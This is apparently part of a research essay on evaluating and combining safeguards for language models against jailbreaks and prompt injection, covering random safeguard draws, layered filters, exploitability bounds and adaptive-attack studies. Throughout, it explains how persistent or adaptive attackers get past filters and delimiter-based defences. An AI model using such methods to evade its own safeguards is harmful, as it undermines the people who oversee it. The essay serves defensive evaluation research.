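This assumes that the draws are independent and that earlier tries against a given safeguard don't affect later ones. The second assumption may be too strong. If each safeguard always treats the same wording the same way, repeating a request won't get it past a safeguard that has already stopped it. The attacker then needs at least one of the three safeguards to fail on that wording. If their failures are independent, the chance of success approaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.892 as the number of tries grows.

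Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this benefit of repetition the "Nag Factor". If a random classifier labels a picture correctly with probability *p*, it labels it correctly *N* times in a row with probability $p^N$. A classifier that fixes its randomness once is also right with probability *p*, but repeating the query doesn't change its answer. They tested this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Accuracy fell as the attacker repeated its attempts when each query used fresh noise, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed constant when every query used the same noise.

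That test covers only an attacker who resubmits the same picture. Fixed noise can be worse than random noise against an attacker who searches for a better picture. Under a strong attack, DiffPure, a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a generative model, kept 88% accuracy with random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Cycling through three noise patterns restored accuracy to 88%, so the noise had to vary but did not have to be unpredictable.

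*ADS-C* (2026), a method for protecting classifiers from copying, makes the random choice depend on the input, so identical queries always get the same answer. A language-model provider could do the same by using a secret function of the prompt to choose the safeguard. Attackers would then gain nothing by resending the same prompt, but changing one word would produce a new random choice. If A1 still works after rewording, trying five versions of it would again succeed about 94% of the time.

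A defence for language-model agents from Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, randomises the text around the user's input. For each request, it picks one of *n* pairs of markers to show the model where the untrusted text begins and ends. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can pretend that the untrusted text has ended. If a correct guess always works and a wrong one works with average probability $\bar p$, each attempt succeeds with probability

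$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar p$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar p$ = 5%, the attack success rate is 5.95%. Adding more pairs can't bring it below 5%, because the remaining successes don't depend on guessing. In tests with 1,200 attack texts, the measured rate was 1.92% on GPT-4 and 8.17% on Llama 3. Wang and colleagues count successes per attack text, but a persistent attacker can try repeatedly. At least one of 20 independent tries would succeed 71% of the time at a rate of 5.95%, and 32% of the time at 1.92%.

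Randomness can still delay an attacker who has to learn from the safeguard's replies. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) compared static defences with ones that switch between models. Attackers needed more queries against the switching defences, but they evaded most defences of either kind within about 100 to 150 queries.

### One draw for each user

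Drawing once per user and keeping the result stops an attacker from waiting for a weaker safeguard. Five tries of A1 then succeed with probability

$$\frac{(1-0.9^5)+(1-0.6^5)+(1-0.2^5)}{3}\approx 0.777$$

That is lower than 0.942 because one user in three faces D1, which usually stops A1 even when it is repeated. But the attacker can try different attacks instead. Against any one safeguard, A1, A2 and A3 have success rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in some order. If the three outcomes are independent for a given safeguard, an attacker who tries each attack once has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.892 of succeeding at least once. With a new draw for each request, the same three tries would succeed 81.8% of the time. Keeping the draw fixed therefore lowers the success rate of an attacker who repeats one attack but raises it for one who varies them. It also lets the attacker learn which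 safeguard it faces and then reuse the attack that works 80% of the time.

The equilibrium guarantee of 0.433 applies to a single attempt, so a provider can get closer to it by making failure costly. Suppose each request gets a new draw and the provider closes the attacker's account after a failed attempt with probability *d*. An attacker with a success rate of *s* per try who continues until it succeeds or loses the account succeeds with probability

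$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)d}$$

For *s* = 0.433, this is 60% if the provider catches half of the failures and 43.3% if it catches all of them. Attackers who open new accounts would undo much of this protection.

### Blocking if any safeguard objects

The provider can also run all three safeguards as filters and send an answer only if none of them blocks it. If D1, D2 and D3 fail independently, A2 gets past all three with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032. The probability is the same for A1 and A3, and 0.027 for A4. The table compares the three arrangements under the independence assumptions above.

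| Attacker's attempts | New draw per request | One draw per user | Block if any objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 once | 43.3% | 43.3% | 3.2% |
| A1, A2 and A3 once each | 81.8% | 89.2% | 9.3% |
| A1 five times | 94.2% | 77.7% | 15.0% |

Harmless requests must also pass every filter. If three filters each wrongly refuse 2% of them, independently of one another, together they refuse 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%. Running three models also takes more compute than running one.

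The 3.2% depends heavily on independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact probability that two safeguards fail on the same input:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. D1 and D2 fail against A1 at rates of 0.1 and 0.4, so they fail together 4% of the time if ρ is zero and 8.4% if ρ is 0.3. In the worst case for all three, D2 and D3 fail on every request where D1 fails, and A1 gets through 10% of the time. But correlation lowers total over-refusal, which stays at 2% if all three filters wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

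Even a correct figure for the known attacks doesn't guarantee the same performance against new ones. The combination of all three filters is a new pure strategy, and an attacker could look for one prompt that defeats all of them, which would add a new column to the payoff matrix.

### Tests of combined safeguards

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports the largest of the recent tests, which evaluated combinations of 15 defences against 19 attacks. Luo and Han allowed 5 to 80 tries per harmful goal, depending on the type of attack, and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. Their strongest combination reduced the attack success rate by an average of 97.4% on two older models. The table shows how three combinations did on newer ones. Without added defences, both models answered all 250 harmless test questions.

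| Combination | Fewer successful attacks, GPT-5.4 mini | Fewer successful attacks, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Two small input filters | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% on both |

Luo and Han's results for single filters suggest that failures overlap. On the older models, the output filters Llama Guard and WildGuard left about 33% and 29% of the original successes, respectively. If they failed independently, the two together would leave about 9.6%, but they left 16.3%. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks with many tries each. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, and the attacks were not designed to get past the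 filters.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did attack the assembled system, using a search that knew about the seven safeguards they had put around Vicuna 7B, an older open model. One safeguard, a separate guard model, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself, which left little room for the others to help. When the other six were attacked separately, all of them failed on the same 47% of requests, so together they should have let through 47% of attacks. They let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member.

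Over-refusal was also worse than predicted. Run separately, the seven safeguards refused a combined 60% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, but the assembled system refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

Safeguards with different designs still tended to fail on the same requests. Much of this overlap arose because some harmful requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for this, the average correlation between failures, for pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model, fell from 0.585 to 0.171. A safeguard's strength also depended on the attacker. A second type of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

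Anthropic's classifiers avoid some of the over-refusal by running filters in sequence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first filter that uses little compute, checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a more accurate filter. The system refuses only if the second filter also flags the conversation, so the first can raise many false alarms. However, an attack gets through if either filter misses it, so the first must be very sensitive. In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple classifier that runs on the protected model's internal activations. The second combines a probe with a separate language model, because the two seem to pick up different signs of harm. This system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation.

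Human red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in an earlier two-stage version in 569,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. Experts outside that test found jailbreaks for the two-stage version that worked on most target questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one found an attack that made the final system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

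A filter can be very reliable when the text it must block is known exactly. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model refined its attacks over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from the target model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Dangerous advice is harder to check for because it has no fixed wording.

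### Averaging, voting and distillation

A mixture can become one model without loss if the loss is convex in the model's outputs. Let $f_i(a)$ be safeguard *i*'s output on attack *a*, such as the probability that the request is harmful, and let $x_i$ be its equilibrium weight. Convexity means that

$$L\Big(\sum_i x_i f_i(a)\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i x_i\,L\big(f_i(a)\big)$$

The left side is the loss of a single filter that averages the outputs, and the right side is the expected loss of the random mixture. Because the inequality holds for every attack, the averaged filter's worst case is at least as good as the mixture's. Suppose a request is harmful, and two equally weighted filters put the probability of harm at 0.9 and 0.1. Their average logarithmic loss is 1.20, while the averaged filter outputs 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. The argument does not extend to averaging the weights of two neural networks,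 which can produce a very different model.

Attack success isn't convex in this sense, because a filter either blocks a request or lets it through. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs an example in which averaging two classifiers produces one that is easier to attack than either. Choosing between classifiers at random can't be easier to attack than the least robust of them.

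A majority vote has a similar problem. *Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (Gupta, Suggala and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for problems with two labels, where the attacker may concentrate on any single example. The vote makes no errors if the mixture's worst-case error is below one half, but its own worst-case error is 1 if the mixture's is above one half. The theorem doesn't apply to the matrix's value of 0.433, even though that is below one half, because each entry in the matrix is an average over many requests. Two of the three safeguards can still fail on the same request, and the vote then fails too.

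The table shows what different rules would achieve in the matrix if all failures and wrongful refusals were independent.

| Rule | A1 gets through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one safeguard at random | 43.3% | 2% |
| Block if any objects | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Block if at least two object | 37.6% | 0.12% |
| Block only if all three object | 89.2% | 0.0008% |

The majority vote could do worse than the random draw if the safeguards' failures are correlated. If D1 and D2 never fail on the same request, but D3 fails whenever either of them does, the majority vote fails on 0.1 + 0.4 = 50% of requests.

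*Distillation* trains one model to imitate others. A provider could train a new model on equal numbers of answers from D1, D2 and D3. With enough data and capacity, the new model would answer each prompt as the random mixture does, and A1 would succeed 43.3% of the time. But if it samples a new answer for each request, repeated attempts work as well against it as against a system that makes a new draw each time. Always choosing the most likely answer would remove the randomness, but the result would resemble a vote. The new model is also reliable only on prompts similar to those in its training data.

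Instead of copying the mixture, the provider could train the new model on each known attack using only answers from the safeguard that handles that attack best. If the model learned to tell the attacks apart, it would do better than the equilibrium mixture and wouldn't need a random draw.

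## Testing whether a trained safeguard can still be exploited

A provider needs to know how often the strongest attack on its safeguard succeeds, however it built the safeguard. In the invented matrix, this rate is the largest entry in the safeguard's row. The provider can't compute it exactly, because no one can list every attack on a language model. But it can find a lower bound by freezing the safeguard, training or searching for a new attacker against it, and measuring how often that attacker succeeds.

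### A lower bound from a fresh attacker

Let $a(D,A)$ be the success rate of attacker *A* against safeguard *D*, and let $\hat A$ be the strongest attacker that the search finds. Then

$$a(D,\hat A)\;\le\;\max_A\, a(D,A)$$

The right-hand side is the true worst case. Exploitability is that worst case minus the value of the game, which is the same for every safeguard and so doesn't affect comparisons between them.

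Timbers and colleagues developed a general method for finding the attacker. Like PSRO, it freezes one player's policy and trains a reply to it by reinforcement learning. Their attacker chooses each move by tree search. It samples the opponent's hidden information, such as its cards, using the probabilities that the opponent's known policy implies. It then plays out possible continuations and scores them with a neural network trained on earlier games. If $b_i$ is the reply found for player *i*, $\pi_{-i}$ the opponent's frozen policy and $v_i$ the player's expected payoff, the approximate NashConv is

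$$\sum_i v_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})$$

The search's estimate can't exceed the exact NashConv, because no reply earns more than the best one. In Leduc poker, the search estimated 4.07 for the random player, against an exact value of 4.74, and 4.46 for the trained agent, against an exact value of 4.78. The two players are almost equally exploitable, but the search makes the trained agent look clearly more exploitable. Comparing lower bounds can therefore rank two safeguards wrongly if the attacker learns better against one of them.

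A search can also fail completely. The same attacker learned to beat a version of a chess program trained for 50,000 updates, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Those versions were still beatable, since even the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think their attacker, which started from a randomly initialised network, had nothing to learn from because it never won.

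The inequality holds for true success rates, but a measured rate can be too high. Suppose a search tries 20 attacks that each succeed 30% of the time and tests each one ten times. The highest measured rate will be 60% or more in about 62% of such searches. Retesting the chosen attack on new attempts removes this bias. A judge that counts harmless answers as failures also inflates the rate, and retesting with the same judge doesn't correct this.

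### Budget, access and starting model

A lower bound means little without a description of the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of one model that tested prompt injections on the defender and shared notes. The attack succeeded in a scenario if the defender made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the results over 100 scenarios for Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, with Google's separate injection defences switched off.

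| Attacking model | Queries allowed per scenario | Defender's reasoning | Scenarios won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | Hidden | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | Visible | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | Hidden | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | Hidden | 34% |

A developer who ran only the first test would report a perfect defence. Learning between scenarios also helped the Argon attacker, which won 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when it started each one without stored strategies and 95% when it could save what had worked earlier.

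Some defences hold for a long time and then fail. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the strongest defences that relied on the target model lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so a 200-round test would have found no serious failure. Plotting the attack success rate against the attacker's budget is therefore more informative than giving a single figure. Timbers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs. Their attacker beat a Go program at every search setting, but took much longer to learn when the program searched more.

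In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of attacker access: to the model's weights and internal activity, to its output probabilities, or only to its final output. Knowing the defence's design also helps the attacker. Against one defence, their search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with it. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day is not secure in the way that cryptography is.

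An attacker's starting point can determine whether it learns at all. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an untrained attacker rarely succeeded against the model Muse-Spark-1.2. An attacker already trained against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 35.5% of cases within ten attempts, and further training against the new target made it stronger. If every attacker in a test starts from the same untrained model, evaluators could mistake a lack of early successes for robustness.

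### Why the success rate during self-play misleads

During self-play, the usual training curve shows the current attacker's success rate against the current defender. Both sides change between measurements. If the defender goes from *D* to *D′* and the attacker from *A* to *A′*, the change in the rate has two parts:

$$a(D',A')-a(D,A)=\underbrace{a(D,A')-a(D,A)}_{\text{change in the attacker}}+\underbrace{a(D',A')-a(D,A')}_{\text{change in the defender}}$$

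Suppose the attacker's success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over a round of training. If the new attacker scores 0.7 against the old defender, the attacker improved by 0.2 and the defender then cut the rate by 0.4. If the new attacker scores only 0.3 against the old defender, the attacker got worse by 0.2 and the defender's training did not lower the new attacker's rate. Both cases produce the same training curve. One possible cause of the second case is that the attacker and defender share weights, which La Malfa and colleagues argue can weaken the attacker as the defender improves.

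A third possibility is that both sides gradually come to improve at only one narrow kind of attack and its defence, so the defender gets no practice against anything else. Both parts of the formula would still show progress.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much an attacker improved and how much less diverse its attacks became. Tava trained a Qwen2.5 14B attacker and a small Phi-4 defender in turns for 12 rounds, in three separate runs. Tava tested the attacker against the original, frozen defender, so the defender's training could not affect the score. The share of 26 harmful requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

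Meanwhile, the attacks became more alike. Tava converted the eight attacks written for each request into numerical vectors and averaged the distances between them. By the end, this average had fallen by 37% to 39%. Some of the fall came from longer attacks, and it was 28% to 32% when comparing attacks of similar length. In one run, 79% of the successful attacks in the final update used the same kind of framing, so the defender encountered little else. Tava stopped training after looking at intermediate results, which makes the size of the fall less certain.

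### Reading a cross-play table

A cross-play table supplies the missing comparisons by testing attackers from every stage against defenders from every stage. The three invented tables below list attack success rates. The training curve shows only the diagonal, which stays at 0.4 in each table.

The first table shows progress.

| | Early attacker | Middle attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
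| Early defender | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Middle defender | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Late defender | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Rates rise along every row because the attackers improve, and fall down every column because the defenders improve.

The second shows cycling.

| | Early attacker | Middle attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early defender | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Middle defender | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
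| Late defender | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each new attacker or defender beats the other side's previous version. But the late defender loses to the early attacker, and the late attacker fails against the early defender. Every row and every column has the same average, so neither side has improved overall.

The third shows forgetting.

| | Early attacker | Middle attacker | Late attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
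| Early defender | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Middle defender | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Late defender | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The late attacker is still the strongest against the early and middle defenders, so the attackers have not cycled. In the first column, however, the rate falls to 0.1 and then rises to 0.6, so the defender has lost a skill it once had. Training on the early attacker again might restore it.

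Kurakin and colleagues provide a real table, here converted to the share of scenarios that the attacker won within 150 queries.

| Defender | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

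These results look mostly like progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash does slightly worse than 3.7 Flash against the two oldest attackers and slightly better against the two newest. These differences are only three to five percentage points, and with 100 scenarios each rate has a standard error of four or five points, so they are weak evidence of a cycle. The four models had not trained against one another in this experiment, so the pattern probably reflects their general ability more than an arms race.

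The tests between training stages of Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red also looked mostly like progress, as did the nine-round contest in Go. However, a cross-play table can reveal cycling and forgetting only among the attackers it includes, so finding new weaknesses requires a new attacker.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, choosing whatever seemed most likely to work against each defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors.

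| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, and the other failed in every case |

One of the trained models had an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, for which training helped only when it included new attacks optimised against the current model. Even that may not be enough, because the secret-based check that failed in every case had been trained with a minimax objective, and its original tests had included some adaptive attacks. None of the 12 defences was trained against a population of learned attackers, so these results don't show whether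 equilibrium training would have done better.

On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

The most recent comparable study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), attacked agents that use websites with pop-ups that looked harmless but led to a harmful action. It tested 10 defence configurations for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that can also read the page's elements. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to 10 tries per page. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times to measure the attack's success.

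The adaptive attacks succeeded on average 91.9% of the time against the first type of agent and 92.0% against the second. Fixed attacks already averaged about 78% and 81%, because 16 of the 21 configurations stopped almost none of them. Adapting helped the attacker most against defences that had seemed to work. For example, the success rate against a detector called SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on the second type of agent. The agent was a small open model with eight billion parameters, so the averages may not apply to stronger models.

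Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. Testing only on attack pages would have missed this increase. The retraining was in effect one round of latest-attack training, and they report no new search for attacks against the retrained detector.

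Smaller experiments found gaps of varying size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. Averaged across defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on one model and the adaptive attacks 41.8%. On another model, the adaptive attacks' success rate was 11.5 points higher. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) found that allowing ten attempts raised success rates by 8 to 40 points. It also found that the fixed benchmark had ranked two defences in the wrong order on one model.

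Adapting an attack does not always make it stronger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the language model. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and a hand-written adaptive one only 2.6%. The defence may be robust, or the adaptive attack may have been poor. Either way, 4.2% is the better lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack.

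### A fair comparison of training opponents

None of these tests shows whether equilibrium weights help. An experiment to find out would change the weights of the training opponents and keep everything else the same:

1. Start three defenders from the same model, with the same rewards and the same harmless prompts.
2. Train each on the same number of attacks. Draw them from the newest attacker for the first defender, uniformly from all past attackers for the second, and by equilibrium weights for the third.
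3. Give each defender the same total compute, including any spent on a payoff table.
4. Freeze the finished defenders and train several new attackers against each, with equal budgets and access and the same range of starting models.
5. Compare the highest success rates at the same over-refusal rate.

The three defenders could share one stored set of attackers, which would isolate the effect of the weights. Training attackers against each defender along the way would instead test the whole method, because the weights also affect which attacks the search finds next.

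Filling in the payoff table for ten attackers and ten defenders, with 100 attempts per pair, takes 10,000 conversations, half as many as GRTS used to train one new model. The other two defenders should get an equal amount of compute for training.

The choice of game also matters, because the equilibrium rule sometimes picks the same opponents as one of the other two rules. In the invented progress table, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the late attacker, as latest-attack training does. In the cycling table, it weights all three attackers equally, as uniform sampling does. All three rules differ only in the forgetting table, where the equilibrium puts a weight of 2/7 on the early attacker, zero on the middle one and 5/7 on the late one. If the researchers find no difference between the rules, they should check whether the opponent mixtures ever differed.

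Random variation between runs could hide a modest effect. In the AdvGRPO experiments, the full method's attack success rate had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across seeds. With three seeds per defender, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of $5.4\sqrt{2/3}\approx 4.4$ points, so a real improvement of five points could easily go unnoticed. Ten seeds would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

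PSRO provides a rough check during training. *Self-Play PSRO* notes that these methods yield an estimate of exploitability because each new attacker trains against a frozen mixture of defenders. But those attackers all come from the same training method and may miss the same weaknesses, so the final test should include attackers with other starting models. It should also cover defenders from several rounds, because during PSRO exploitability can rise before it falls.

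The published results for GRTS, GPT-Red, Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame don't include this three-way comparison. *PoolFlip* compared a mixture of past attackers with the newest one, but it used a simple security game and scripted attackers in the final test. Language-model experiments often lack a defender trained on uniformly weighted past attackers, so a benefit of variety can be mistaken for a benefit of equilibrium weights. Many also lack new attackers trained against the finished defender, a comparison at equal over-refusal, or enough seeds. Tava acknowledges that a single training setup can't show whether co-training caused the loss of diversity, and lists a run with a frozen defender among the missing controls.

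Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison using board and dice games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They tested seven algorithms, including PSRO, a version of fictitious play and three forms of self-play, on five games with hidden information that were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. This took 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

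Self-play had the lowest exploitability overall. PSRO did poorly on three games, and on a fourth it reached an equilibrium in only some runs. These forms of self-play reward randomness and limit the size of each update, which helps prevent cycling. Because the algorithms differ in more than their opponents, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equilibrium weights. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving beyond 10 million steps. Even so, the results show that a method designed to approach equilibrium can be more exploitable than well-tuned self-play after the same number of training steps.
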